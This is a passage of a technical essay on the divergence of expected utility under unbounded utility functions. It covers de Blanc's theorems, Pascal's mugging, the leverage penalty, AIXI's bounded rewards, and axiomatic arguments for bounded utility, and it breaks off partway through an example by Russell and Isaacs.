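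The argument applies for infinitely many j, but we also need infinitely many different hypotheses. In the table, program 1 holds the record for j = 1, 2 and 3, so all three values of j lead to the same hypothesis. De Blanc doesn't show that there are infinitely many different hypotheses, but this is easy to prove. Each hypothesis gives k a fixed, finite utility, so the utilities from any finite set of hypotheses have a maximum. The utilities in the chain must be at least B(j), which eventually exceeds any such maximum, so the chain must include infinitely many hypotheses.

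The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 in absolute value. Cancellation between positive and negative terms cannot make it converge, because the running total keeps jumping by at least 1 whatever order we add the terms in. The jumps have no upper limit. For example, if we replace q with a million times q, which is also computable, the same argument gives infinitely many terms of at least a million in absolute value.

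For some utility functions, we can see the divergence without using B. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes programs that reproduce all the agent's past observations and then create m↑↑↑m long, happy lives. The programs differ only in the number m. Writing m takes about log₂ m bits, so under Solomonoff's prior, each program's probability is roughly a constant divided by m. If every life adds the same amount of utility, the terms in the expected utility sum grow enormously as m increases.

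De Blanc's proof also covers computable priors that fall more steeply with complexity and penalise these programs much more heavily. If a prior gave them probabilities proportional to 1/(m↑↑↑m)², their contributions to the expected utility would have a finite sum, but the proof would still apply because B eventually overtakes any penalty that a program can calculate. For the same reason, choosing a different programming language does not avoid the theorem.

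### Small probabilities and slowly growing utilities

Suppose a hypothesis needs a program of 1,000 bits and has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If it predicts a utility of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, like each outcome of the St Petersburg gamble. But a program of this length can easily calculate 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If the hypothesis predicts that utility instead, it contributes about 10 to the power (10¹⁰⁰ − 301), and subtracting 301 barely changes an exponent with 101 digits.

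Someone might try to reduce the problem by valuing large outputs much less, but utility can still be unbounded. Suppose the utility of an output is the number of times we must take its base-10 logarithm to reach 1 or less. The outputs 10, 10¹⁰ and 10 to the power 10¹⁰ then have utilities of only 1, 2 and 3. This function grows far more slowly than Bernoulli's logarithm, but it has no upper limit.

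To get a utility of 10⁴⁰⁰, an environment has to return a tower of tens with 10⁴⁰⁰ levels. Nobody could write out its digits, but a short program can describe it by starting with 10 and repeatedly raising 10 to the power of the last result until the tower has that many levels. If this program and the record of the tests fit into 1,000 bits, the hypothesis contributes about 10⁻³⁰¹ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁹.

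For every utility function that meets the theorem's assumptions, G searches for an output with enough utility, however large. The instructions for calculating V add a fixed number of bits to the program, whatever the target. A utility function that grows more slowly therefore requires much larger outputs, but the programs that produce them need not be much longer. The argument fails only if the utility grows so slowly that no unbounded computable function stays below it.

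### Why every untested act is affected

De Blanc's agent faces a St Petersburg gamble even if nobody offers it one, because the probabilities and prizes come from its own uncertainty about the environment. Jeffrey's reply that the person offering the game must be lying therefore does not help. To avoid the problem, the agent would have to give zero probability to hypotheses that fit everything it has observed.

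More evidence does not solve the problem either. If the agent tests input k, the expected utility of k becomes a known, finite number, but infinitely many inputs remain untested. Even after a million tests that all return 5, some remaining hypotheses predict 5 for those inputs and a vast number for the next one. Ruling out other hypotheses raises the probabilities of those that remain, so each still has a positive lower bound.

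In the model, the same input always produces the same output, so an agent could keep repeating a tested act. Repeating an act exactly would be difficult in ordinary life. If an input represents an act together with all its circumstances, taking an umbrella on a walk today is not the same input as taking one yesterday, and nearly every real choice would count as untested.

If no output has negative utility, every untested act has an expected utility of plus infinity, while every tested act has a finite one. The agent would give up the best result it had found to try any new act, and would be indifferent among the new acts. This seems an even worse problem for guiding action than the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, which does not affect choices when the agent is certain that the gamble is not on offer.

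Divergence remains a problem if we compare two untested acts, a and b, by taking the difference between their utilities under each hypothesis and adding up the differences. De Blanc's proof does not show this as it stands, because each hypothesis it uses returns the same number for every untested input, so the differences are zero. But we can change G so that its programs return 0 for b and a vast number for a. If we also raise the target utility enough to allow for the utility of the output 0, the differences are as large as before. The same chain of inequalities then gives infinitely many terms of at least 1, so the sum diverges.

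In the 2007 model, the agent performs one act, the environment returns one number, and that number determines the utility. The problem therefore does not depend on an infinite future, and the heat death of the universe would not remove it. Discounting later rewards might help an agent whose utility is a sum over time, but it cannot change the value of a single immediate outcome.

### A proposed counterexample

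*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent that appears to contradict the theorem. The utility of an output is simply the output itself, so utility is unbounded. The possible environments are f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, where fᵢ(k) = (2(1 − 1/2ᵏ))ⁱ. Whatever the agent does, the output of fᵢ is always less than 2ⁱ. Environment fᵢ has probability 3/4ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of any act is therefore less than

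3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + … = 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3.

The counterexample's arithmetic is correct. Some of its outputs are fractions, which de Blanc's model does not allow, but rounding them down would fix that. The serious mistake is in the choice of environments. The post argues that a counterexample can use any case the theorem covers, and so any set of hypotheses. Several people replied that the theorem does not leave this choice open. The agent's hypotheses must include every computable function that fits the inputs it has tested and their results.

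One reply constructs a hypothesis missing from the post's list, a function that agrees with f₄ on all the tested inputs but gives different outputs everywhere else. This function is computable and also fits the tests, so an agent that considers f₄ must consider it too. The example therefore does not meet the theorem's assumptions and is not a counterexample. The author accepted the correction.

The author then suggested that the paper had a different flaw. If there were as many hypotheses as real numbers, they could not all have positive probabilities that add up to 1. But every computable function has a program, which is a finite string of symbols, and we can number all finite strings. So there are only as many computable functions as natural numbers, and they can all have positive probabilities, as in the prior that gives program n the weight 1/2ⁿ.

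Another commenter proposed making hypotheses less probable if they predict high utilities. If we number the genuine hypotheses and give hypothesis n a probability proportional to 1/2ⁿ divided by its utility, and the utilities are all at least 1, then the expected utility is finite, because the division cancels the utility in each term. The probabilities can be scaled to add up to 1, which answers the post author's objection that they might not. The real difficulty, as a further reply pointed out, is that we have to find out what a program returns to calculate its penalty, and some programs never stop. A prior like this can exist, but it has no computable lower bound, so the theorem does not apply to it.

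One commenter in the discussion warned that it is easy to "oversell" the theorem, because the agent must have a lower limit for the probability of each program before it knows whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis. This criticism is fair, though the requirement is not arbitrary. Another commenter proved that no program can list exactly those computable functions that give an output for every input and fit the tests. If such a list existed, we could write a program that agrees with the tests but, on the nth untested input, returns 1 more than the nth function on the list. The new function would belong on the list but differ from every function on it.

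Wyeth and Hutter describe a similar obstacle in Solomonoff's method of prediction. No algorithm can determine which programs give complete probability distributions, so the method also has to include those that don't. An agent that forms its prior by weighting programs will therefore naturally meet de Blanc's requirement. An agent that forms its prior in some other way may not, so the post goes too far when it concludes that an unbounded utility function is useless.

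## De Blanc's 2009 theorem and ways to restore convergence

The agent in de Blanc's 2007 model can avoid an undefined expected utility by repeating an act it has already tested. This option is not available in his 2009 model, where the agent acts repeatedly in an environment that may respond differently each time. De Blanc proves that if this agent's utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can detect, no policy has a finite expected utility, not even the policy of doing nothing.

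### An agent that acts and perceives in turns

In each cycle of De Blanc's model, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception, both represented as natural numbers. The environment is an unknown function that takes all the agent's actions so far and returns the next perception, so the same action may bring a 5 in one cycle and a 0 in a later one. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history of actions and perceptions. A policy and an environment together determine an infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function assigns each such sequence a finite number.

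As in the 2007 paper, the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a lower bound for each of these probabilities. The condition on utility has to change, because no program can read an infinite sequence to the end. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if, for any level of utility, a program can find a finite beginning of a sequence that guarantees at least that much utility, however the sequence continues.

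Suppose an agent perceives 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad one, and that utility is the number of good days before the first bad day. If no bad day ever comes, let the utility be 0, since it has to be finite. A sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 0 has utility 3 whatever follows, and one that begins with a thousand 1s and then a 0 has utility 1,000. The theorem requires these beginnings to be compatible with what the agent has already seen. If the agent has already had a bad day, its utility is fixed and its expected utility does not diverge.

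The theorem states that if utility is computably unbounded from above, every policy's expected utility is plus infinity or undefined. It is plus infinity if utility is bounded from below, because the negative terms then have a finite sum. If utility is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

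### What the second proof adds

The core of the proof is the same as in 2007. The new work is in turning a large number into a whole environment.

Suppose a program outputs 900. De Blanc's construction searches for a beginning that guarantees a utility of at least 900. The program that evaluates beginnings may run forever on some of them, so the search can't wait for it to finish on one before trying the next. Instead, the search runs it for a few steps on the first candidate, then for a few more on the first two, and so on, until it returns at least 900 for one of them. The new environment sends the perceptions in that beginning one at a time and then repeats some fixed perception forever. For the agent that counts good days, it would send a 1 at least 900 times, then a 0.

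This environment sends the agent the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so the same list of environments makes every policy's expected utility diverge.

The 2009 proof also treats learning explicitly, with a prior that the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each cycle. As in 2007, more evidence does not help, because every environment in the proof fits it. (The proof has the same small gap as the 2007 one for programs that never stop, and the same repair works.)

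De Blanc lists four ways to restore convergence: make utility depend on something other than perceptions, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer hypotheses, or bound utility. Bounding utility certainly works, but it has drawbacks. The other three are less reliable than the list suggests.

### Utility that depends on the world

De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions the most questionable part of his model. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. If utility depends on the world, the theorem no longer applies, because the perceptions an environment produces do not determine how much utility it contains.

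Expected utility may then converge. Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of other minds in the world, and the agent believes, whatever it perceives, that there are n of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is 2, even though its perceptions could still follow any computable function.

However, this agent's beliefs about minds do not come from an algorithmic prior. If it instead gives every computable world a positive probability, weighted by the length of its program, the problem returns. The programs that reproduce the agent's past and then create m↑↑↑m happy lives already describe worlds, and the utility of those worlds comes from the lives, not from what the agent will perceive. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* extends this argument informally to agents that don't simply count lives. A program could search for a world that provably has more than some target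 utility and then create it. The search has to use proofs because simulating the candidate worlds might create happiness or suffering and change the total.

The argument is a sketch and assumes that some of a program's calculations are preparation rather than part of the real world. But it is enough to show that caring about the world doesn't by itself make expected utility finite.

### Kolmogorov complexity as utility

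To show that an uncomputable utility function can avoid the theorem, de Blanc describes an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. Kolmogorov complexity has no upper limit, and no program can calculate it. De Blanc says every policy then has finite expected utility, but whether it does depends on the prior.

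It is true for the prior he uses as an example, which gives program number i the weight 1/2ⁱ. We can describe the program by its number, which takes about log₂ i bits, or at most about 2 log₂ i if the description must also mark where it ends. If the agent follows a computable policy, the complexity of its perceptions is therefore at most 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of log₂ i / 2ⁱ is about 0.73, so the expected utility is finite.

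The weights 1/2ⁱ fall extremely fast, though. There are about a thousand ten-bit programs, and the last has a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas Solomonoff's prior would give it about 2⁻¹⁰. With weights like Solomonoff's, the expected complexity is infinite.

The reason is that the average complexity is infinite under the distribution that gives each finite string of bits the probability 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the string's complexity. Tadaki (2008) proved this in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*. The average is the sum of K × 2⁻ᴷ over all strings, which is also the distribution's Shannon entropy in bits.

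The proof uses the property that makes the distribution universal. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, it gives every string at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as any other distribution that a program can approximate from below. Suppose the sum were a finite number d. Then the numbers K × 2⁻ᴷ / d would add up to 1. A program could approximate them from below by looking for shorter and shorter descriptions of each string, leaving out a few very simple strings. So for some constant c, every remaining string would satisfy

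K × 2⁻ᴷ / d ≤ c × 2⁻ᴷ,

which means that K is at most cd. But only finitely many strings have descriptions of any given length, so complexity has no upper limit, and the sum cannot be finite.

This applies to de Blanc's agent because each finite string has its own environment, which repeats the recorded history, sends the string in a code that marks its end, and then sends zeros forever. The complexity of the whole sequence differs from that of the string by at most a constant, and the environment's probability is at least a constant fraction of 2⁻ᴷ. The expected utility is therefore infinite.

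Making utility grow more slowly hardly helps, because Tadaki's theorem also applies to the logarithm of K, rounded down, and to the logarithm of that. An uncomputable utility function can therefore restore convergence, but de Blanc's example does so only for some of the priors his theorem covers. His example would also be a strange goal, since random noise has the highest complexity.

### Priors that penalise high utility

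Instead of changing the utility function, we could change the probabilities. A commenter on the supposed counterexample to the 2007 theorem proposed dividing a hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts. That utility depends on the act, so a penalty based on one act may be too small for another. We can extend the idea to cover every act in the 2007 model at once.

Number the computable hypotheses that fit the evidence f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let Mₙ be the largest absolute utility that fₙ predicts for any of the acts 1 to n, and set

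p(fₙ) = c × 2⁻ⁿ / (1 + Mₙ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For act 7, the first six hypotheses each contribute a finite amount to expected utility. From the seventh hypothesis onwards, act 7 is among the acts used to calculate Mₙ, so its utility is at most Mₙ and each term is less than c/2ⁿ. These terms add up to less than c/64. The same argument works for any other act, so every expected utility is finite even though utility is unbounded. In the 2009 model, we can do the same with a numbered list of all computable policies in place of the acts.

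De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior, just as it does not apply to the commenter's, because the prior has no computable lower bound. If it had one, L, then c/L would be a computable upper bound on Mₙ, and no such bound exists.

The prior makes beliefs depend on desires, which is a bigger problem than its uncomputability. Two agents with the same evidence would disagree about the facts because they value different things. Someone who loved gold would have to think a vast gold deposit less likely than someone who didn't care about gold would. This might be acceptable if there were an independent reason to think high-stakes hypotheses are less likely.

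Yudkowsky considered one such reason in *Pascal's Mugging*. Solomonoff's prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time. If simulating a life takes at least one step, a program that creates N lives and then stops must run for at least N steps. Dividing its probability by the number of steps would therefore cancel the number of lives. Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. One objection is that this penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computation than real galaxies. De Blanc's suggestion of ruling some hypotheses out entirely is open to a stronger version of this objection, because no evidence could raise their probability above zero.

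### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's version of *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. He promises to return the next day with twice its value, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal replies that this larger promise is less likely to be kept, since he doubts the mugger has that much money.

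The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will deliver whatever he promises, however generous. The wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, so he hands over his wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is to name a probability before he hears how large the promise is. He could have protected himself by repeating his earlier reply and lowering the probability at least as fast as the number of days rose. An agent with an algorithmic prior cannot consistently do this, because a short program can describe an enormous number.

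Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he says he would assign a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸ to a random person's claim to have such powers. Even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives might not be worth five dollars, because a full description of the mugger's world, including its physics and his state of mind, could easily take more than 332 bits, which gives it a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This reply fails if the mugger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) of lives, because nobody can plausibly claim that the story takes a googol bits to describe.

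Some people reply that the mugger might just as well do the opposite of what he says, but this works only if the vast gains and losses cancel exactly. As one commenter on the 2007 post pointed out, people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If the mugger is even slightly more likely to save the lives when paid than when refused, that difference in probability multiplied by a googolplex still outweighs the five dollars.

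### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to make the probability fall with the number of lives. Suppose one person in a world of N people decides what happens to all the others. Someone who doesn't yet know which person they are has only a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He allows for some shared responsibility, which raises the limit to about 100 in N, but this makes no real difference when N is a googolplex.

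The penalty cancels the stakes, because a 1 in N chance of saving N lives is worth one life, whatever N is. This alone does not make expected utility finite, because there are infinitely many possible values of N and each would contribute one life. If we also keep the usual penalty for complexity, a hypothesis of b bits contributes about 2⁻ᵇ lives, and the sum over all hypotheses is finite.

Hanson's argument has an advantage over dividing by utility because it relies on how few people can be in a position of great influence. But for the same reason, it applies only to some kinds of value. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so counting people gives no penalty. We could count moments of life instead, since few moments can decide the fate of so many others. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises the harder case of beings that matter morally but are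 not agents. If the person deciding could not have been one of these beings, it is unclear why their number should make that person less likely to face the decision. The penalty also fails to cancel the stakes if utility rises faster than the number of beings affected.

### Evidence that cannot overcome the prior

Yudkowsky's main objection to the leverage penalty is that it seems to make agents ignore overwhelming evidence. He imagines the mugger tearing open the sky and displaying an image of himself at a keyboard, ready to save a googolplex of people. Someone who started with a probability of one in a googolplex would need about a googol bits of evidence to take the claim seriously. No one can receive that much through their senses, and even if they seemed to receive far less, it would be more likely that their neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the experience.

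The same reasoning could interfere with ordinary science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds a few simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive now could then affect all those lives by causing or preventing human extinction, so a colleague who uses the leverage penalty tells the physicist that the equations must be wrong.

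The penalty causes no such trouble with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the universe we can reach might one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes only 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more by looking around a room, provided that the experience is not a simulation or a hallucination. The leverage penalty therefore does not justify dismissing every claim to unusual influence.

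An agent with the penalty still reacts to evidence, even for the larger numbers. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, and the tear in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Seeing the tear raises the probability that he is telling the truth from 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to a billion in 3↑↑↑3. Multiplying by the number of lives gives an expected gain of a billion lives, so the agent pays the five dollars. It would do the same if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives.

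Yudkowsky finds this answer "a bit suspicious", because the agent pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. The answer gives the right behaviour towards the mugger, but the physicist's colleague must still either reject the equations or believe that he isn't really living at the start of the vast future they predict. Either belief could affect his other decisions.

Yudkowsky would respond to the torn sky by questioning his prior. If people see strong evidence for something they thought had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, they probably miscalculated that number. This is good advice for people, who can't work out everything their assumptions imply. But it leaves open what the corrected prior should be, and an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would not have made such a mistake. Yudkowsky still preferred a combination of leverage and complexity penalties to any alternative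 he knew, though he described the proposal as weak and the problem as "wide-open".

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The 2007 *Pascal's Mugging* also asks whether people simply ignore sufficiently small probabilities. For example, an agent could ignore every outcome with a probability below one in a million. The St Petersburg gamble would then have an expected utility of 19, because the first heads has a 1 in 524,288 chance of coming on toss 19 and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of coming on toss 20.

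This answer depends on treating each toss as a separate outcome. With the same gamble and the same threshold, we could instead group everything from toss 20 onwards into one outcome, "at least nineteen tails in a row". Its probability is 1 in 524,288, which is above the threshold, so the agent has to include it, and its contribution to the expected utility is infinite.

Dividing outcomes more finely causes the opposite problem. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a player who ignored outcomes that improbable would have none left to consider. De Blanc's agent has a similar problem, because each of its hypotheses specifies the environment's response to every possible series of actions. If the environment looks like a series of random coin tosses, a hypothesis that gives the next hundred results exactly may have a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.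 All the hypotheses could fall below the threshold, even though those that predict heads on the next toss have a combined probability of one half.

Combining all outcomes with the same utility would not reliably fix this, because a trivial difference, such as a penny more or less in each case, would split them up again.

A better rule is to rank the outcomes by utility and leave out the very best and the very worst, up to a combined probability of one in a million at each end. This rule does not depend on how we describe the outcomes. If we count the omitted outcomes as zero, the St Petersburg gamble has an expected utility of 20, and even de Blanc's agent gets finite expected utilities, because the remaining utilities are bounded.

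The threshold is still arbitrary, and a slightly lower one may reverse the decision of an agent with an algorithmic prior. The utilities grow so much faster than the probabilities shrink that the outcomes just above the threshold can outweigh all the others, and lowering it slightly includes outcomes that are vastly better or worse.

The rule also has trouble with repeated risks. If each car journey carries a one-in-two-million chance of a fatal crash, a driver following the rule may ignore it every time. But over 20,000 journeys, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Whether the driver should wear a seat belt would then depend on whether we count the journeys as 20,000 separate decisions or as one.

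### Finite values in AIXI

Standard AIXI keeps the full set of computable hypotheses and avoids divergence by restricting the rewards. In the formula that Wyeth and Hutter give, the value of a policy is the expected sum

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γₜ is the weight that the agent gives to that step. The rewards come from a finite set, and the weights have a finite sum. If no reward is above 10 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, no policy can be worth more than 10.

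Both restrictions are necessary. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity. If the rewards were discounted with these weights but had no limit, a reward of 4ᵗ at step t would contribute 2ᵗ, and the sum would again diverge.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop making predictions. Researchers often treat this as the agent's death, with no reward afterwards. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, but each time it chooses 2, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With the weights above, always choosing 1 is worth 1, while always choosing 2 is worth 2/3.

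Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance. They use the Choquet integral, a generalised form of expected value that, for bounded utility, assumes the worst future the hypotheses leave open. This does not solve de Blanc's problem, because the integral is always finite for bounded utility but may be infinite for an unbounded utility function that is never negative.

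When they replace rewards with a general utility function, Wyeth and Hutter require it to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have close utilities. They add this condition to ensure that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. No reward reaches 1, so every policy has a finite value. Convergence alone therefore does not guarantee an optimal policy.

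The continuity condition also rules out unbounded utility, because AIXI has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Suppose there were histories with utilities above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on. Infinitely many of them would share the same first step, infinitely many of those would share the same second step, and continuing this way would give a complete history h. For any number and any point in h, some history that agrees with h up to that point would have a utility above that number. But continuity requires histories that agree with h for long enough to have utilities close to that of h, which is finite.

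De Blanc's 2009 theorem has no such condition, and it allows infinitely many possible perceptions. Even with only two possible perceptions, utility can be unbounded if it is discontinuous, as it is for the agent that counts good days before the first bad one. For that agent, an endless run of good days has utility 0, but a million good days followed by a bad one have utility 1,000,000.

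## The case for bounded utility and what it costs

A bounded utility function is the only repair on de Blanc's list that guarantees finite expected utilities whatever the agent believes. That makes a bound convenient, but it doesn't show that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. Several arguments try to show this, most of them by starting from principles about preference that don't refer to bounds and deriving a contradiction for any agent with unbounded utility.

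### Savage's seventh axiom

Savage's theory has seven axioms. The first six are enough for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and the seventh extends the theory to the rest. The seventh is roughly that if one act is at least as good as every outcome a second act could have, then the first act is at least as good as the second. This seems hard to deny, but in 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that all seven axioms together imply bounded utility.

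The St Petersburg gamble, with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, shows why. Savage counts every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world as an act, so if utility has no upper limit, his theory includes a gamble of this kind. Raising the prize for heads on the first toss from 2 to 4 must make the gamble better, because it gives a better prize half the time and never a worse one. But the original gamble is better than any prize of finite utility, so it is better than every prize in the improved gamble. By the seventh axiom, the original is then at least as good as the improved gamble, which is a contradiction.

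Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms allow unbounded utility if they cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that standard axiom systems for expected utility typically require utility to be bounded.

### Aumann's long and happy life

In 1977, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued for an upper bound on utility without using infinitely many outcomes. Lehmann summarises the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. Suppose immediate death has utility 0 and a long and happy life has utility 1. If utility has no upper limit, some prize has a utility above a billion. Someone who maximises expected utility should then give up the long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of that prize, with immediate death otherwise. Aumann thought it very unreasonable that, however small the chance, some prize would be large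 enough to justify the exchange.

Lehmann finds the argument convincing against unbounded utility, but not against infinite utility. Suppose that a long and happy life is infinitely better than death or any sum of money, and that nothing is better than such a life. Then no prize could tempt anyone to give it up. A dying patient with these values would accept surgery with any chance of success, however small, and Lehmann does not think this would be irrational.

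Aumann's argument relies on an intuition about tiny chances of vast prizes. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) distrust such intuitions because people are bad at judging large quantities. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000. Aumann's example also concerns only what a person wants for their own life. Someone could agree that no personal reward is worth near-certain death and still think the value of saving others has no limit.

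### Outcomes that keep more than doubling

In 2022, the computer scientist Paul Christiano published several impossibility results that do not even assume a utility function. They concern preferences among lotteries, where A < B means that B is better than A, and ½A + ½B is an even chance of A or B. The simplest result shows that three principles are inconsistent:

- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
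- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless list of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. In symbols, X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁, X₁ < ½X₀ + ½X₂, X₂ < ½X₀ + ½X₄, and so on.
- Dominance: if Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, then p₀A₀ + p₁A₁ + … < p₀B₀ + p₁B₁ + …

The agent may be unable to rank some lotteries, and its preferences need not be transitive. Now consider the lottery

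X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

We can split the one-half chance of X₀ into chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and pair each with the equal chance of another outcome:

X∞ = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

The table compares the two descriptions, using utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 as an example.

| Probability | First description | Its utility | Second description | Its expected utility |
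|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | 0 | ½X₀ + ½X₁ | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | X₁ | 1 | ½X₀ + ½X₂ | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | X₂ | 3 | ½X₀ + ½X₄ | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | X₄ | 9 | ½X₀ + ½X₈ | 13.5 |

The second description is better in every row, so dominance gives X∞ < X∞. Antisymmetry rules this out.

Both descriptions give every outcome exactly the same probability. We rearrange only the probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, so the order makes no difference. This is unlike the Pasadena game, where reordering can produce any total.

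An agent could reject dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as tied or incomparable. It would then see no improvement in getting an extra dollar in every outcome of such a lottery. A more attractive reply is that this version of dominance is too strong, because it compares lotteries with lotteries instead of prizes with prizes. Someone can hold that a gamble is better if it gives a better prize however the coin lands, without accepting that infinitely many improvements like those in the table together must make a gamble better.

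Christiano later gave a proof with a weaker form of dominance: if each Bᵢ is at least as good as Aᵢ, then the mixture of the Bs is at least as good as the mixture of the As. In symbols, if Aᵢ ≤ Bᵢ for every i, then p₀A₀ + p₁A₁ + … ≤ p₀B₀ + p₁B₁ + … The proof also uses transitivity and a principle that Christiano calls intermediate mixtures: when B is better than A, any lottery that gives each of them a positive probability is better than A and worse than B. In symbols, A < qB + (1 − q)A < B for every q strictly between 0 and 1. This time, each outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before:

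X = 1/3 X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + …

Replacing X₁ with X₀ cannot improve the lottery. There is now a 5/9 chance of X₀. We pair 4/9 of this with the equal chances of X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂, and so on, so replacing each pair with the lesser outcome cannot improve the lottery either. This gives

Y = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + 32/243 X₄ + …

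So X is at least as good as Y. But X is the same as a 3/4 chance of Y and a 1/4 chance of X₀. Since Y is better than X₀, Y is better than X by intermediate mixtures.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, an even simpler principle fails, which Christiano calls weak dominance. It holds that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some outcome X is itself worse than X. Formally, if every Bᵢ < X, then p₀B₀ + p₁B₁ + … < X, and likewise with >. Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and let X₀ have utility 0.

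If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than X₀. For example, the first pair consists of a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, which has an expected utility of −1/3. Weak dominance then makes the whole lottery worse than X₀. But we could instead leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first outcome and each of these pairs are better than X₀, so weak dominance also makes the whole lottery better than X₀.

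If the outcomes are X₁, X₋₂, X₄, X₋₈ and so on, the assumption about utility is that X₁ > X₀, ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₋₂ < X₀, ⅔X₋₂ + ⅓X₄ > X₀, and so on, with the direction alternating. Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility. He suggests that anyone who refuses should consider giving up probability as a way to represent uncertainty, which would be a far bigger change to decision theory.

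### Swapping a known prize for a new gamble

Russell and Isaacs reach a similar result by extending the independence axiom from finite mixtures to infinite ones. Under their principle, countable independence, if each Yᵢ is at least as good as Xᵢ, then p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + … is at least as good as p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + …, and is better if at least one Yᵢ with positive probability is better than Xᵢ.

The St Petersburg gamble violates countable independence. We can describe it as a mixture of its prizes, or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. The gamble is better than each of its prizes, so the principle implies that it is better than itself.

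To show why an agent should accept the principle, Russell and Isaacs describe what happens to one that doesn't. Suppose an agent values each extra dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, A. It can hear the result, then keep the prize or give it up and pay $100 for B, a new gamble that uses a different coin.

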